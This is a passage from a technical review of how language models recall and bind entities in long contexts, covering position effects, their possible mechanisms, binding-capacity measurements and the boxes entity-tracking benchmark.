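The researchers suggest that this combination might explain the "lost in the middle" effect, in which models use information from the middle of a long text less well than information from its beginning or end. Zhou makes a similar suggestion about crowded addresses. The proposal makes sense because in short texts the name compensates for a blurred order signal and accuracy stays high, so errors should appear once the name weakens too.

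The location of the loss fits less well, because it covers the second to roughly the tenth group, so the low point should come soon after the beginning of the list rather than at its centre. The experiment also measures which signal controls a patched answer, not how often the model answers correctly without a patch. Extending the account to ordinary errors would require evidence that they increase where both signals are weak and that the wrong answers tend to come from neighbouring groups.

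Gemma 2's design may also contribute. Its context window is 8,192 tokens, which the longest texts exceed, and every other layer can attend directly only to the most recent 4,096. With 500 tokens between groups, those layers cannot attend directly from the final token to roughly the first half of the list. That limit would not explain why the first group survives, but it could produce much of the contrast between the two halves. Repeating the test on a model whose layers can all attend to the whole text would show how much of the loss comes from the filler itself.

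## Where do the advantages of first and last items come from?

The "lost in the middle" effect became known through experiments on texts much longer than a list of twenty groups. In *Lost in the Middle*, Liu, Lin and colleagues (2023) gave models a question and 10, 20 or 30 short Wikipedia passages, only one of which contained the answer. Accuracy was usually highest when that passage was at the beginning or end of the prompt, so plotting accuracy against position gave a U-shaped curve. GPT-3.5-Turbo's accuracy could drop by more than 20% depending on the passage's position. With 20 or 30 passages, its worst score was below the 56.1% it reached with no passages. Psychologists call such differences *serial position effects*, with *primacy* meaning an advantage for early items and *recency* an advantage for late ones.

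A second task was closer to entity binding. The models received 75, 140 or 300 pairs of random identifiers and had to return the identifier paired with a given one. Claude-1.3 was nearly perfect at every length, but GPT-3.5-Turbo and MPT-30B-Instruct did worst on pairs in the middle. These lists have more pairs than the lists of people and foods, and each identifier has 36 characters, so they contain far more text.

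Liu and colleagues then put the question both before and after the pairs, and accuracy became almost perfect. Because the model can attend only to earlier text, its state at a pair can record whether that pair answers the question only if the question comes first. The architecture was the same in both conditions, so any bias it has toward the ends of the list doesn't prevent the model from retrieving the middle pairs. On the passage task, however, repeating the question made little difference.

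*HELMET* (2024) extended the test to 128,000 tokens, with the answer at six evenly spaced depths. The models generally did best when the answer was near the end, and on long inputs they often did better when it was in the middle than at the start. These results come from models from 2024 or earlier, so they don't show how strong the effect is in the leading models of 2026.

### Does training reward both ends?

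Salvatore, Wang and Zhang (2025), in a paper also titled *Lost in the Middle*, propose that the U-shape is an adaptation to the training data, where some texts require information from anywhere in the context and others mostly require what came last. To test this, they trained two sizes of GPT-2 and a 1-billion-parameter Llama-3.2 model from random weights on lists of 64 nouns. The models had to produce the whole list in any order in *free recall*, and only the last *n* nouns, with *n* between 1 and 7, in *running span*.

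After training on free recall alone, all three models recalled almost every noun, so the primacy effect appeared mainly in their tendency to start with the first nouns. After training on running span alone, they produced later nouns more often. That result is less informative than it looks. If every *n* is equally likely, the task asks for the noun *k* places from the end with probability

(8 − *k*) / 7

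This value is 1 for the last noun and 1/7 for the seventh from the end, so even a model that made no errors would produce a recency curve.

Joint training is a better test. The model had to give the last *n* nouns and then the whole list, and a model without a position bias would have a flat recall curve for the whole list. Both GPT-2 models produced a U-shaped curve. Llama still recalled nearly everything, but it started its answers from both ends of the list. Salvatore and colleagues also replaced recall with filling in blanks in a sequence of symbols. The GPT-2 models again produced a clear U-shape, and Llama produced a much weaker one.

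Training demands directly explain recency, the advantage of the last items, because running span rewards memory for the end of the list. Free recall rewards every position equally, so training demands alone don't explain primacy, the advantage of the first items. Salvatore and colleagues attribute primacy to free recall combined with left-to-right processing. A recurrent network trained on free recall favoured the beginning of the list, while T5, whose encoder reads the list in both directions, did not. The two networks also differ in other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reading direction.

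These lists contained single nouns, so the proposed effect applies to any token, not just to pairs. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) studied pairs in *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers*. Their small attention networks read eight items, each followed by its label, and had to give the label that matched a final item. The test items came from classes that were absent in training, so the network had to get the label from the list. When the training questions were always about the first or last pair, two-layer networks with position encodings developed a U-shape. The U-shape did not appear when the questions were spread evenly over the list, or with the other uneven distributions they tried.

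Training can also reduce the effect in a full-sized model. *Make Your LLM Fully Utilize the Context* (2024) trained Mistral-7B further on questions about texts of 4,000 to 32,000 tokens, where the answer could depend on a segment of about 128 tokens anywhere in the text. The resulting model, FILM-7B, lost much less information from the middle. This doesn't show that the original training data caused the problem, since better training could also compensate for a bias in the architecture.

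### What does the architecture favour before training?

Chowdhury (2026), in *Lost in the Middle at Birth*, argues that transformers have a U-shaped bias before they learn anything. In a network with random weights, queries and keys are unrelated, so each token divides its attention almost evenly among itself and all earlier tokens. One layer then has this effect on a token's state:

new state = (1 − *α*) · old state + *α* · average of all states up to this token

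The first term is the residual stream and the second is attention. For a text of four tokens, this gives the following shares of influence on the state at the last token:

| Network | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Token 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One layer, attention only (*α* = 1) | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| Two layers, attention only | 52% | 27% | 15% | 6% |
| Two layers, *α* = ½ | 26% | 19% | 16% | 39% |

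In the second row, the last token takes a quarter of its new state from each of the four states below it. Token 1 makes up all of the first state, half of the second, one-third of the third and a quarter of the fourth, so its share of the new state is ¼ × (1 + ½ + ⅓ + ¼), or 52%. Early tokens gain because they reach the end along more paths, and each further layer adds more. The residual stream adds a direct path from the last token to itself, which produces the rise in the third row.

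For long texts, Chowdhury derives a formula for the attention-only case. If *x* is a token's relative position, from 0 at the start to 1 at the end, its influence after *H* layers is proportional to

(ln 1/*x*)^(*H* − 1) / (*H* − 1)!

In theory, with two or more layers, an input's influence on the final state rises without limit toward the start of the sequence and falls to zero at the end. Chowdhury compared a version of the theory that includes the residual stream with an untrained 24-layer Qwen2 network on 2,048 tokens, measuring influence as how strongly a small change to each input would change the final state. The predicted and measured rankings of positions were almost identical, with a correlation of 0.99.

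The profile also stayed nearly the same when Chowdhury removed the *rotary position encoding*. This encoding rotates each query and key by an angle that depends on its position, so how well they match depends on the distance between them. Rotating a random vector gives another random vector, so the encoding can't create a preference in an untrained network.

The theory explains primacy better than recency. In the table, influence falls from token 1 to token 3 and rises only at token 4, the final token. In Chowdhury's formula for deep networks, influence also rises only at the final token. When a question follows a list, the final token belongs to the question, and the last pair comes before it, where influence is close to its lowest. Random weights therefore favor the first pair but not the last.

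Training seems to change this. Chowdhury found that the U-shape remained in a pretrained version of the same network, with sharp peaks at the boundaries between unrelated chunks of text. Chowdhury also describes the peak at the final token as spreading backward, which could help the last items in a list. But the paper states that the measure is not retrieval accuracy, and a network with random weights can't retrieve anything.

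### Masks, distance and attention sinks in trained models

Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues (2026), in *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers*, applied a similar calculation to ten trained models with 3 to 176 billion parameters. They replaced the fixed *α* with measurements of how much attention contributes to each layer. The causal mask shifts influence toward the start, while a strong residual stream and encodings that favour nearby tokens shift it toward the end. A calculation with attention alone puts nearly all the influence on the first token. The average distance between the predicted and measured influence profiles was 0.62 with that calculation and 0.09 with theirs.

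Herasimchyk and colleagues also changed the strength of attention in six models. Primacy and recency moved in the predicted direction in all 24 comparisons, which is good evidence that this balance controls influence. They again measured influence rather than recall, and they leave the connection to retrieval for future work.

Position encodings could explain recency for the last few items as well as for the final token, because they favour a whole stretch of nearby text. Wu and colleagues show how this preference competes with the mask. They analyse a simple encoding that subtracts *m* from the attention score for every token of distance. After *t* layers, the most influential token is about

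*t* / (e^*m* − 1)

tokens back. With 24 layers, that is 37 tokens for *m* = 0.5 and 228 tokens for *m* = 0.1. More layers move the peak toward the beginning of the text, and a stronger distance penalty moves it toward the end. The rotary encoding has a weaker effect of the same kind. It can't be the only source of the U-shape, since MPT-30B-Instruct uses a distance penalty instead and also did badly in the middle.

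The item–label task shows that the mask affects pairs too. When training favoured no position, deeper networks were still biased towards early pairs with every encoding, and the encodings that favour nearby tokens reduced this bias. But these tests placed the same item at two positions and varied which one had the right label, so they measured which of two equally good matches the network selects. Such a bias need not cause errors in a list where every name occurs once.

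An *attention sink* is a token, usually the first, that receives a large share of attention whatever it contains. Salvatore and colleagues disrupted attention in layers with strong sinks on the first token. Free recall got worse across the list, most of all for the first item, while running span hardly changed. In the GPT-2 models trained on both tasks, the U-shape disappeared. Disrupting attention to other positions harmed performance only locally.

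So sinks, or something else in those layers, seem to support recall of the whole list. The disruption affected whole attention layers, including heads that may do other work. It is less clear why sinks would favour the first noun, because the first token in these prompts was a start marker.

The mask, the encodings and the sinks operate on all tokens, not only those in pairs, so they should favour the beginning or end of the whole text, which may not be the beginning or end of the list. The causal mask also isn't necessary for a U-shape. Liu and colleagues tested encoder–decoder models, which process the prompt in both directions. Position made little difference to performance on prompts up to the training length, but longer prompts produced a U-shape.

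### Do induction heads favour the ends?

An *induction head* is an attention head that finds an earlier copy of the current token and attends to the token that followed it. If a text contains "Tim tea" and later "Tim", the head raises the probability of "tea" as the next token. Induction heads are therefore a natural candidate for how models retrieve pairs.

Bajaj, Mistry and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning*, borrowed the idea of free recall from psychology but measured only the next token. They gave models 500 common words in random order, then repeated a word from the middle, and averaged the results over 5,000 orders to remove the effects of meaning. Five of the eight models, drawn from the Llama, Mistral, Qwen and Gemma families, gave the highest probability to the word that had followed the repeated one. In the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-7B, this probability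 was 0.0042 after they removed one induction head, 0.0002 after they removed 100, and 0.0059 after they removed 100 random heads instead.

Removing these induction heads didn't eliminate recency. Words near the end of the list often became more probable, and removing random heads had the same effect. Recency in this test must therefore have another source, which induction heads may even counteract.

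Induction heads do matter for recall in a fixed order. In another test, the models had to repeat a list of 14 letters after seeing ten examples of the task. After producing one letter, the instruction-tuned Llama-3.1-8B produced the next one in the list with probability 0.98. Removing 50 induction heads lowered this to 0.28, while removing 50 random heads lowered it only to 0.90.

An induction head looks for a match at any position, so the basic mechanism doesn't predict an advantage for first or last items. It can retrieve the other member of a pair only when that member directly follows the repeated token. In "Tim loves tea", "loves" follows "Tim", so a model needs further steps to reach "tea".

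### A check on models without attention

Mamba is a *state-space model*. It has no attention and instead carries a running memory from token to token:

memory at *t* = *A*ₜ · memory at *t* − 1 + *B*ₜ · input at *t*

*A*ₜ determines how much old memory survives, and *B*ₜ determines how strongly the new input enters. A memory channel that keeps 99% of its content at each token has 37% of an input left after 100 tokens, while one that keeps 99.9% has 90% left.

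*Emergence of Primacy and Recency Effect in Mamba* (Airlangga, AlQuabeh et al., 2025) tested two such models on lists of 8 to 128 statements, such as "Mike likes Sara. Olivier likes Alice". When asked to complete "Mike likes", Falcon Mamba 7B produced a U-shaped accuracy curve. Mamba has no attention sinks or rotary encodings, so neither can be necessary for a U-shape on entity pairs. But like most transformers, it processes text from left to right and learns to predict the next token.

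The last items have an advantage (recency) because memory of earlier items decays. When Airlangga and colleagues put random tokens between the list and the question, accuracy dropped, especially for the last statements. They attribute the advantage of the first items (primacy) to a small set of channels with very slow decay. When they cleared these channels at the first statement, recall of that statement fell sharply, while clearing random channels had little effect.

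That experiment shows that the first statement depends on these channels, but not that they preserve it better than later ones. Clearing a channel at the first statement can't erase statements the model hasn't read yet. A channel that keeps the first statement should keep the middle ones at least as well, since they have had less time to decay. Something else must also make early inputs stronger or easier to find. One possibility is that the memory normally starts at zero. When Airlangga and colleagues gave one layer random starting values instead, recall improved mainly in the middle.

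The dip was deeper when every statement used the same verb than when the verbs varied. Part of Mamba's difficulty therefore seems to come from similarity between the pairs, since position in the text can't explain this difference.

A direct comparison also found no consistent split between the architectures. In *Beyond Semantics*, Bajaj, Mistry and colleagues (2025) tested four transformers, two Mamba models and RecurrentGemma, which combines recurrence with attention over short distances. They repeated one token throughout a random text and measured which of the tokens that had followed it each model predicted next. Mistral favored tokens that had followed late occurrences, while Falcon-Mamba favored those that had followed early ones. Gemma favored tokens from the middle of the text when there were few repetitions and from the end when there were many.

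In a second test, the text contained five short episodes separated by 200 random tokens, each made of a unique cue, a token common to all five and a unique target. Given one cue and the common token, Llama, Mistral, Qwen, Gemma and RecurrentGemma mostly gave the right target the highest probability. The detailed results in *Beyond Semantics* mostly show an advantage for recent episodes, although its abstract describes retrieval as weakest in the middle. The two Mamba models were less reliable, particularly near the end, where they should have done best if decay alone determined recall.

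### Which experiments would separate the causes?

The simplest experiment would put several hundred tokens of filler before the first pair. If the first pair's advantage comes from the mask and the attention sink, which favour the beginning of the text, it should shrink. If it comes from the order signal, which blurs in the middle of the list, it should remain, because the pair is still first in the list. Filler after the last pair would similarly test whether that pair's advantage comes from recency.

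Another experiment could test whether the bias applies to pairs or to individual tokens. After the same list, researchers could ask a model which of two foods the text mentioned and, separately, what Joe loves. Accuracy for items in the middle should dip on both questions if models make less use of all tokens there, but only on the second if the difficulty lies in finding the right pair.

To separate the effects of training from those of architecture, researchers could train identical networks on lists of pairs, with most questions about the middle of the list. If the curve comes from the training questions, accuracy should peak in the middle. If the early pairs keep an advantage that grows with the number of layers, the causal mask is the more likely explanation. Repeating the training with a network that reads in both directions would test this further.

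The calculations of influence need to be tested on recall. Herasimchyk and colleagues can shift influence toward either end by changing the strength of attention. If influence causes the U-shape, shifting it toward one end should raise accuracy for pairs at that end. Removing induction heads during the same task would show whether accuracy falls equally at every position, as expected if they are a general retrieval mechanism, or mainly at the ends.

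## How does recall fall as more pairs are added?

A pair's position in a list affects recall, but recall can also fall across the whole list as more pairs are added. This second effect is hard to isolate because each added pair also makes the text longer. Experiments on this question mostly use static lists, in which no fact changes after it first appears.

### Load or length?

Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested whether the shift away from the positional mechanism comes from the number of entity groups or the length of the text. They took lists of 3 to 19 groups and added sentences without entities until each text was as long as a list of 20. The mix of mechanisms stayed close to what it had been without padding, so it depends mainly on the number of groups. However, the experiment covers only short texts and measures patched answers, not ordinary accuracy.

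Liu (2026), in *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, measured retrieval accuracy in much longer texts, using five open models with 0.5 to 3 billion parameters. With neutral filler, accuracy stayed at 97–100%, even at 32,000 tokens for Qwen2.5-1.5B. When Liu replaced filler with statements in the same format as the evidence, accuracy fell to 11–21%. Across 126,473 trials, the logarithm of the text's length explained at most 8% of the variance in the loss.

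Competing statements lower accuracy most when they fit the question as well as the right one does. *Context Poisoning as Extreme-Value Attention Interference in Long-Context Language Models* (2026) describes a search for a numeric code among 20, 50 or 100 distractors. Codes with a different label, such as "backup code", left accuracy at 100%. Sentences identical to the right one except for the number lowered accuracy to 7% or less. One such sentence among fifty distractors reduced accuracy by about a third, and two reduced it by about two-thirds.

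This steep effect seems to come more from ambiguity than from load, as in a list with two people called Joe. If three sentences fit the question equally well, even a perfect reader has to guess and will be right 33% of the time, about what the model scored with two rivals. The condition with different labels is a better comparison for lists in which every name occurs once, and the model made no errors in that condition.

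Length can still reduce recall on its own when a text is longer than those the model was trained on. *Screening Is Enough* (2026) tests recall of six-digit numbers assigned to letters, keeping the number of different letters fixed as the text grows. A transformer pretrained on texts of 4,096 tokens recalled the numbers less and less well as the text grew past that length, despite an adjustment to its position encoding.

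Longer input may also make a model worse at using a fact it can still find. In *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025), essay text separated the evidence from the question. On the Var Sum task, Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy fell by 59% from a baseline of 96%, while its retrieval score fell by only 8%. Researchers can study length alone by hiding the filler from the model's attention. Liu found this method misleading for retrieval, because hiding 32,000 tokens of filler lowered retrieval performance by 46 percentage points, while leaving the same filler visible did not lower it.

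### How is capacity measured?

*In-Context Binding Capacity in Language Models* is a September 2026 preprint by Manas Ravulapalli and Samrath Chadha of Efficient Computation Inc., a small company. It measures how many pairs a model can hold before recall breaks down. Each text lists *n* pairs in the form "entity: task", sometimes followed by filler, and ends with a prompt for one entity's task. An answer counts as correct if the right task has the highest logit among the pool of 25 tasks. The test therefore measures only the model's next-token prediction, and the model can't reason in writing first.

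There are two levels of guessing. A model that picks at random from the pool is right 4% of the time. A model that remembers which tasks are in the list but not who has them is right 1/*n* of the time, if all the tasks are different. Ravulapalli and Chadha use the 4% level throughout, because the other one changes with the load. They define *retained performance* as

*r*(*n*) = (recall with *n* pairs − 0.04) / (recall with one pair − 0.04)

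A model's *ceiling* is its recall with one pair. Retained performance, *r*, is 1 when recall is at the ceiling and 0 when it is at chance. *K50* is the number of pairs at which a curve fitted to *r* crosses one half. A cruder measure, *k\**, is the smallest tested number of pairs at which recall is below the midpoint between the ceiling and chance.

A threshold such as *k\** can make a gradual decline look sudden. If the midpoint is 50% and recall slips from 51% to 49% between two loads, the model passes at the first and fails at the second, although almost nothing has changed. The full recall curves fit a gradual decline:

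*r*(*n*) = 1 / (1 + (*n*/K50)^*β*)

The exponent *β* sets how steeply performance falls, and it ranged from 0.5 to 1.8 in eleven models. With *β* = 1, a model at twice its K50 retains a third of its performance.

The choice of the 4% level inflates the lowest scores. Take a model that always names one of the listed tasks but ignores who has it:

| Pairs in the list | 1 | 2 | 3 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
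| Recall without any binding | 100% | 50% | 33% | 12.5% |
| Retained performance | 1.00 | 0.48 | 0.31 | 0.09 |

Without binding, a model's recall curve crosses one half at 1.9 pairs, so a K50 near 2 is hard to distinguish from no binding. A *k\** of 2 or 3 is also hard to distinguish from no binding, because a model can pass at two pairs by doing only slightly better than guessing.

K50 also doesn't indicate how many pairs a model can recall reliably. Suppose one model has a K50 of 30 and a *β* of 0.6, and another has a K50 of 15 and a *β* of 1.6. The first falls to 75% of its single-pair performance at about 5 pairs and the second at about 7.5, so the model with the lower K50 is better for anyone who needs high recall. Ravulapalli and Chadha did not observe such a reversal, but in their data, the models with a higher K50 did tend to have flatter curves.

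A task that needs several pairs at once is harder still. If a model recalls each of 20 pairs in 99% of texts, it recalls all 20 in between 80% and 99% of texts, depending on how often the errors occur in the same texts. If the errors are independent, it recalls all 20 in 82% of texts.

### Capacity and model size

Ravulapalli and Chadha measured full recall curves for twelve models with up to 3 billion parameters, in lists of up to 64 pairs. OLMo-2-1B was still above its midpoint at 64, so its K50 is unknown. For the other eleven, which come from four families, they fitted

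K50 = *c* · (number of parameters)^0.82

Doubling the parameters multiplies K50 by about 1.8 on this line. The confidence interval for the exponent runs from 0.67 to 1.25, or a factor of 1.6 to 2.4 per doubling. This interval includes 1, so K50 could also be proportional to the parameter count. The fit explains 73% of the variance (*R*² = 0.73).

The preprint extends the line to a model with 5 million parameters and gets 0.14 pairs. Working back from that figure puts the line at roughly 2 pairs at 125 million parameters, 11 at 1 billion and 25 at 2.8 billion. Individual models can be far from the line. OPT-1.3B has a K50 of 38, nearly three times the line's value for a model of its size. A model without any binding would score about 2 pairs, so the smallest models may be poor evidence of how binding grows with size. The line also can't continue down to 0.14, because *r* is 1 at one pair and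 K50 must therefore be greater than 1.

The area under the retained-performance curve, which exists for all twelve models, also rises with size (*R*² = 0.80), so the relation to size doesn't depend on using the midpoint or on leaving out OLMo-2-1B. However, Ravulapalli and Chadha found the K50 relation after looking at the data and describe it as awaiting a preregistered replication. They also didn't hold length constant as they added pairs, though length is unlikely to be the main cause of the fall in recall, because neutral filler mattered little in Liu's much longer texts.

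The bigger problem is that the numbers may not apply to other tasks and models. The fitted line gives a model with 2 billion parameters a K50 of about 19, so it should lose about half its performance with twenty pairs. Yet in tests by Gur-Arieh and colleagues, gemma-2-2b-it answered almost every question correctly with that many pairs. It is a newer, instruction-tuned model, and their texts use full sentences rather than bare pairs. Either difference could explain the better result.

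### Older and newer training recipes

A wider sweep by Ravulapalli and Chadha covers 30 models from ten families, with up to 12 billion parameters, but reports only *k\**. They excluded Pythia-70M, which recalled even a single pair only 7% of the time. The other values range from 3 to 24, and 24 means "24 or more" because the test had no further entities to add. In two families, size had very different effects:

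| Family | Parameters | *k\** |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 410 million, 1.4, 2.8, 6.9 and 12 billion | 3, 4, 6, 4, 4 |
| Qwen2.5 | 0.5, 1.5, 3 and 7 billion | 3, 10, 24 or more, 16 |

Pythia hardly improved over a 29-fold increase in size. Qwen2.5 improved a great deal up to 3 billion parameters, but the 7-billion model did worse than the 3-billion one. The median *k\** was 3 for models with training recipes from before 2023 and 16 for modern ones. The two groups overlap, since OLMoE, a modern model, has a *k\** of 6 and the older OPT-6.7B has 24.

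"Recipe" here covers the training data, the tokenizer, the optimiser, the architecture and the date, so the comparison can't show which of them matters. Later training to follow instructions doesn't seem to be the cause, because OLMo-2-7B had a *k\** of 16 as a base model and after each of three further stages of training. Its recall curves could still have differed between stages, even though *k\** was the same.

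The recipe effect disappears in the eleven-model fit. When Ravulapalli and Chadha added recipe to the fit alongside size, its coefficient was 0.12, with an interval from −0.52 to 0.36. This is weak evidence against an effect, because only three of the eleven models are modern, and all of them are small. In the sweep, the smallest Qwen2.5 and Pythia models both score 3, and the two families differ only at larger sizes, most of which the fit leaves out. The fit also excludes OLMo-2-1B, the strongest case for modern recipes, whose K50 is above 64, several times the fitted value for its size.

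The two sets of measurements also conflict on GPT-2. In the sweep, all three GPT-2 models have a *k\** of 3. In the second set, the GPT-2 family did so badly on a single pair that Ravulapalli and Chadha excluded it. They attribute the conflict to a difference between the instruments but don't identify the cause, and the sweep's public data don't include the recall curves that would help find it. Without GPT-2, the median for older recipes rises only from 3 to 4.

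The conflict is larger for OPT-1.3B, whose *k\** in the sweep is 10 but whose K50 is 38. If its recall stays above the midpoint until about 38 pairs, the model should have passed at 10. The preprint doesn't discuss this. So *k\** and K50 aren't interchangeable, and the sweep is better evidence for a broad difference between model generations than for the capacity of any one model.

### Filler between the list and the question

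When Ravulapalli and Chadha also put 256 tokens of unrelated filler after the list, recall of a single pair fell by a median of 14 percentage points. Pythia-410M lost 54 points, while Qwen2.5-1.5B lost only 2, which fits its resistance to filler in Liu's tests.

Whether filler also reduces capacity depends on the definition. Measured against the ceiling without filler, K50 fell to about 54% of its original value in the median model. Measured against each model's new, lower ceiling, it stayed at 96%. An invented example shows how both can be true. Suppose filler lowers single-pair recall from 95% to 75%. The share of above-chance performance that survives at one pair is

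*g* = (0.75 − 0.04) / (0.95 − 0.04) = 0.78

Suppose also that recall, as a fraction of the new ceiling, declines with load exactly as before, so the K50 is still 10 and *β* is still 1. To reach half of the *old* ceiling, the model must retain 1/(2*g*), or 64%, of the new one, which it does only up to 5.6 pairs. Capacity measured against the old ceiling therefore drops by almost half, even though extra pairs reduce recall by the same proportion as before.

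Another of their tests suggests that this explanation is incomplete. They tested eight models on eight pairs with varying amounts of filler. Median recall was 54% without filler and 20% with 256 tokens of it, so the median fell about two-thirds of the way to the 4% level. With 256 tokens, every model scored between 10% and 31%, while guessing among the listed tasks would give 12.5%. If filler only lowered the ceiling, recall at eight pairs should fall by the same proportion as at one pair, where the median loss was only about 15%. The two tests used different sets of models, so a direct check would have to compare one and eight pairs in the same model.

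The models with the highest capacity without filler did not consistently lose recall most slowly as filler was added, so resistance to filler seems to be partly a separate ability.

### Can overlap between names explain the errors?

If a model represents two people by similar vectors, it could confuse their tasks. To look for this effect, Ravulapalli and Chadha measured how many dimensions the states at the entity tokens occupy and how much these states overlap on average. Across the 29 models of the sweep, *k\** was higher in models whose states occupied more dimensions (correlation 0.64) and lower in models whose states overlapped more (−0.52). But the models come from only ten families, and the comparison doesn't test whether these measures predict capacity within a family.

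The measurements are doubtful. Ravulapalli and Chadha no longer have the script that produced them, so they can't confirm which tokens it used. When they measured eight models again, they found that a model's state at an entity mostly reflects the entity's place in the list. In seven of the eight, place accounted for at least 98% of the variance. After they removed the effect of place, the average overlap between entities was below 0.01 in every model, which makes confusion of this kind unlikely.

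They then tried to predict seven models' errors on individual questions. Predictions based only on the pair's position in the list scored between 0.59 and 0.84, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Adding the overlap as a predictor changed these scores by less than 0.005.

Overlap didn't predict the wrong answers either. The model gave the task of the most similar entity in 12–19% of its errors, against 20% expected by chance. Wrong answers also came from neighbours in the list no more often than chance, which counts against a simple version of the idea that crowded order signals cause ordinary errors. However, these texts had 256 tokens of filler between the list and the question, and recall showed an advantage for early items but none for late ones. The combined causal model of Gur-Arieh and colleagues might predict the errors better, since it also includes the name and the pointer.

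### Larger and newer models

Capacities of 10 or 20 pairs don't carry over to frontier models. In *Facts as First-Class Objects*, Zahn and Chana (2026) gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 between 10 and 7,000 invented facts about the effects of drug compounds. The largest list filled 97.5% of the model's 200,000-token context window. Average accuracy was 99–100% at every size, with no dip for facts in the middle of the list. Accuracy was also 100% on a set of 1,000 facts in which many differed only in the name of a mutation.

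Zahn and Chana asked only 10 to 30 questions per list, repeated with five random seeds, so even 150 correct answers out of 150 are compatible with an error rate of about 2%. They propose replacing facts in the prompt with an external database and had expected recall to decline, so the result goes against their own argument. The task does favour lookup by name, because each question repeats the codes of the compound and the target. Together these codes identify a single fact, so the model needs no order signal.

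GPT-4o, an older model, did much worse in the same study, but its scores don't resemble a capacity curve. With 1,000 facts, it scored 93% with one random seed and 0% with the other four. Zahn and Chana suggest that it may have hit a hard limit on text length or refused to answer.

The eight-needle version of OpenAI's MRCR is a harder test for these models. A long conversation contains eight identical requests, such as for a poem on the same subject, and the model must reproduce the response to one of them, such as the third, using their order to tell them apart. In March 2026, the blog post *Long Context Benchmarks* listed scores of 76% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 24.5% for Gemini 3 Pro at 1 million tokens, and 36.6% for GPT-5.4 at 512,000 to 1 million tokens.

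Six months later, the scores in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement were much higher:

| Length of the conversation in tokens | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| 256,000–512,000 | 91.5% | 100.0% |
| 512,000–1 million | 73.8% | 96.3% |

The company reported these figures itself, and each is the best score at any level of reasoning effort. Both lengths have eight matching requests, so the drop in the second row comes from length or from the other material in the conversation, not from the number of requests.

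None of these results gives a K50 for a frontier model. Accuracy in the drug test never fell to the midpoint, and this version of MRCR doesn't vary the load. Large models can still fail at moderate loads on other tasks. In *Unable to Forget* (2025), where the text keeps changing the values, Llama 4 Maverick's accuracy fell from nearly 100% with two tracked items to under 5% with 46 at the same text length. The models also answer differently, since a model that reasons before answering can search a conversation step by step and count the matches, whereas the small models in the capacity tests had to produce the right task as their next token.

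## What changes when the facts are updated along the way?

In a static list, every statement stays true, so a model can answer by finding the right one. When later sentences change the facts, an earlier statement may be out of date, and the model has to work out the current *state* from several sentences. For example, a model might read, "The apple is in Box A, the book is in Box B, and Box C is empty. Move the contents of Box A to Box C. Move the contents of Box C to Box B."

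| | Box A | Box B | Box C |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | apple | book | empty |
| After the first move | empty | book | apple |
| After the second move | empty | book, apple | empty |

Asked what Box B contains, a model that looks up the original pair answers "the book" and misses the apple. Asked where the apple is, it answers "Box A", which is now empty. It makes both mistakes whether it finds the pair by position, name or pointer, because the pair itself is out of date. The second move doesn't mention the apple either, so the model has to know what Box C held at that point.

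The wording can make this much easier. If the second move were "Move the apple from Box C to Box B", a model could ignore the first move and read the destination from the last clause that names the apple.

### The boxes benchmark

Kim and Schuster (2023), in *Entity Tracking in Language Models*, turned such texts into a benchmark. Each text describes seven boxes with up to three objects each, then up to twelve operations that put objects into a box, remove them or move them to another box. An answer is correct only if it lists exactly the right objects. The baseline draws up to three objects at random from the clauses that mention the box.

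The box experiment separated boxes that had changed from boxes that had not, because an earlier test with beakers of coloured liquid had hidden the difference. In 87.6% of the beaker cases, the beaker either kept its initial contents or ended up empty. Accuracy was 86.8% on those cases and 3.1% on the rest.

On the new benchmark, GPT-3 and two Flan-T5 models mostly repeated the boxes' initial contents. In the main comparison, only a GPT-3.5 model consistently beat the baseline on boxes whose contents had changed. Its accuracy fell as operations accumulated but was still above 25% after seven operations on the same box. When some operations moved "the contents" of a box without naming them, its accuracy fell quickly towards the baseline.

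Kim, Schuster and Toshniwal (2024), in *Code Pretraining Improves Entity Tracking Abilities of Language Models*, later tested open models. Llama 7B was right on 97.9% of the boxes that no operation had affected and on 4.3% of the others. The best model, an instruction-tuned Code Llama with 70 billion parameters, was right on 64.9% of the affected boxes.

Zilu Tang and co-workers give newer results in *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, on a reworded version of the task. The table shows accuracy, rounded to whole percentages:

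| Operations on the box in question | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama-13B, two worked examples | 16 | 12 | 6 | 9 | 8 | 9 | 7 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, no examples | 29 | 56 | 27 | 43 | 30 | 50 | 26 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, two worked examples | 91 | 74 | 72 | 66 | 69 | 67 | 57 |

The zigzag in the second row probably comes from the test, not from tracking. Most boxes start with one object, and an operation usually adds or removes one. After an odd number of operations, a box tends to be empty or hold two objects, and the model finds either case harder to report than a single object. The prompt without examples ends in "contains the", which leaves no natural way to say "nothing". With worked examples the zigzag mostly disappears, and accuracy falls from 91% to 57%.

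None of these studies tested the leading models of 2026. Scores from different years aren't directly comparable because the wording and the number of objects per box changed.

### How a model applies an operation

Tang and co-workers also looked inside these models and found that putting an object into a box seems to work like any other binding. In CodeLlama-13B, the positional signal for an added object used the same directions in the last-token state as the signal for an object that was in the box from the start. The model seems to collect information about one box once the question names it, rather than updating a record of all seven boxes as it reads.

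Removal works differently. The model marks the removed object with a tag at the object's own token, and the tag lowers the score of that object whichever box the question is about. In the standard benchmark this shortcut does no harm, because no object occurs in two boxes and every removal is valid. Tang and co-workers therefore wrote texts in which it should fail, and counted how often the model wrongly left out the object:

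| Text and question | CodeLlama-13B | Llama-3.1-70B |
|---|---|---|
| The hat is in Box 3. An instruction removes "the hat" from Box 0. What is in Box 3? | 84% | 49% |
| Boxes 0 and 3 each hold a pill. An instruction removes the pill from Box 0. What is in Box 3? | 56% | 27% |
| An instruction removes the peach from Box 1, and another puts it into Box 0. What is in Box 0? | 62% | 1% |

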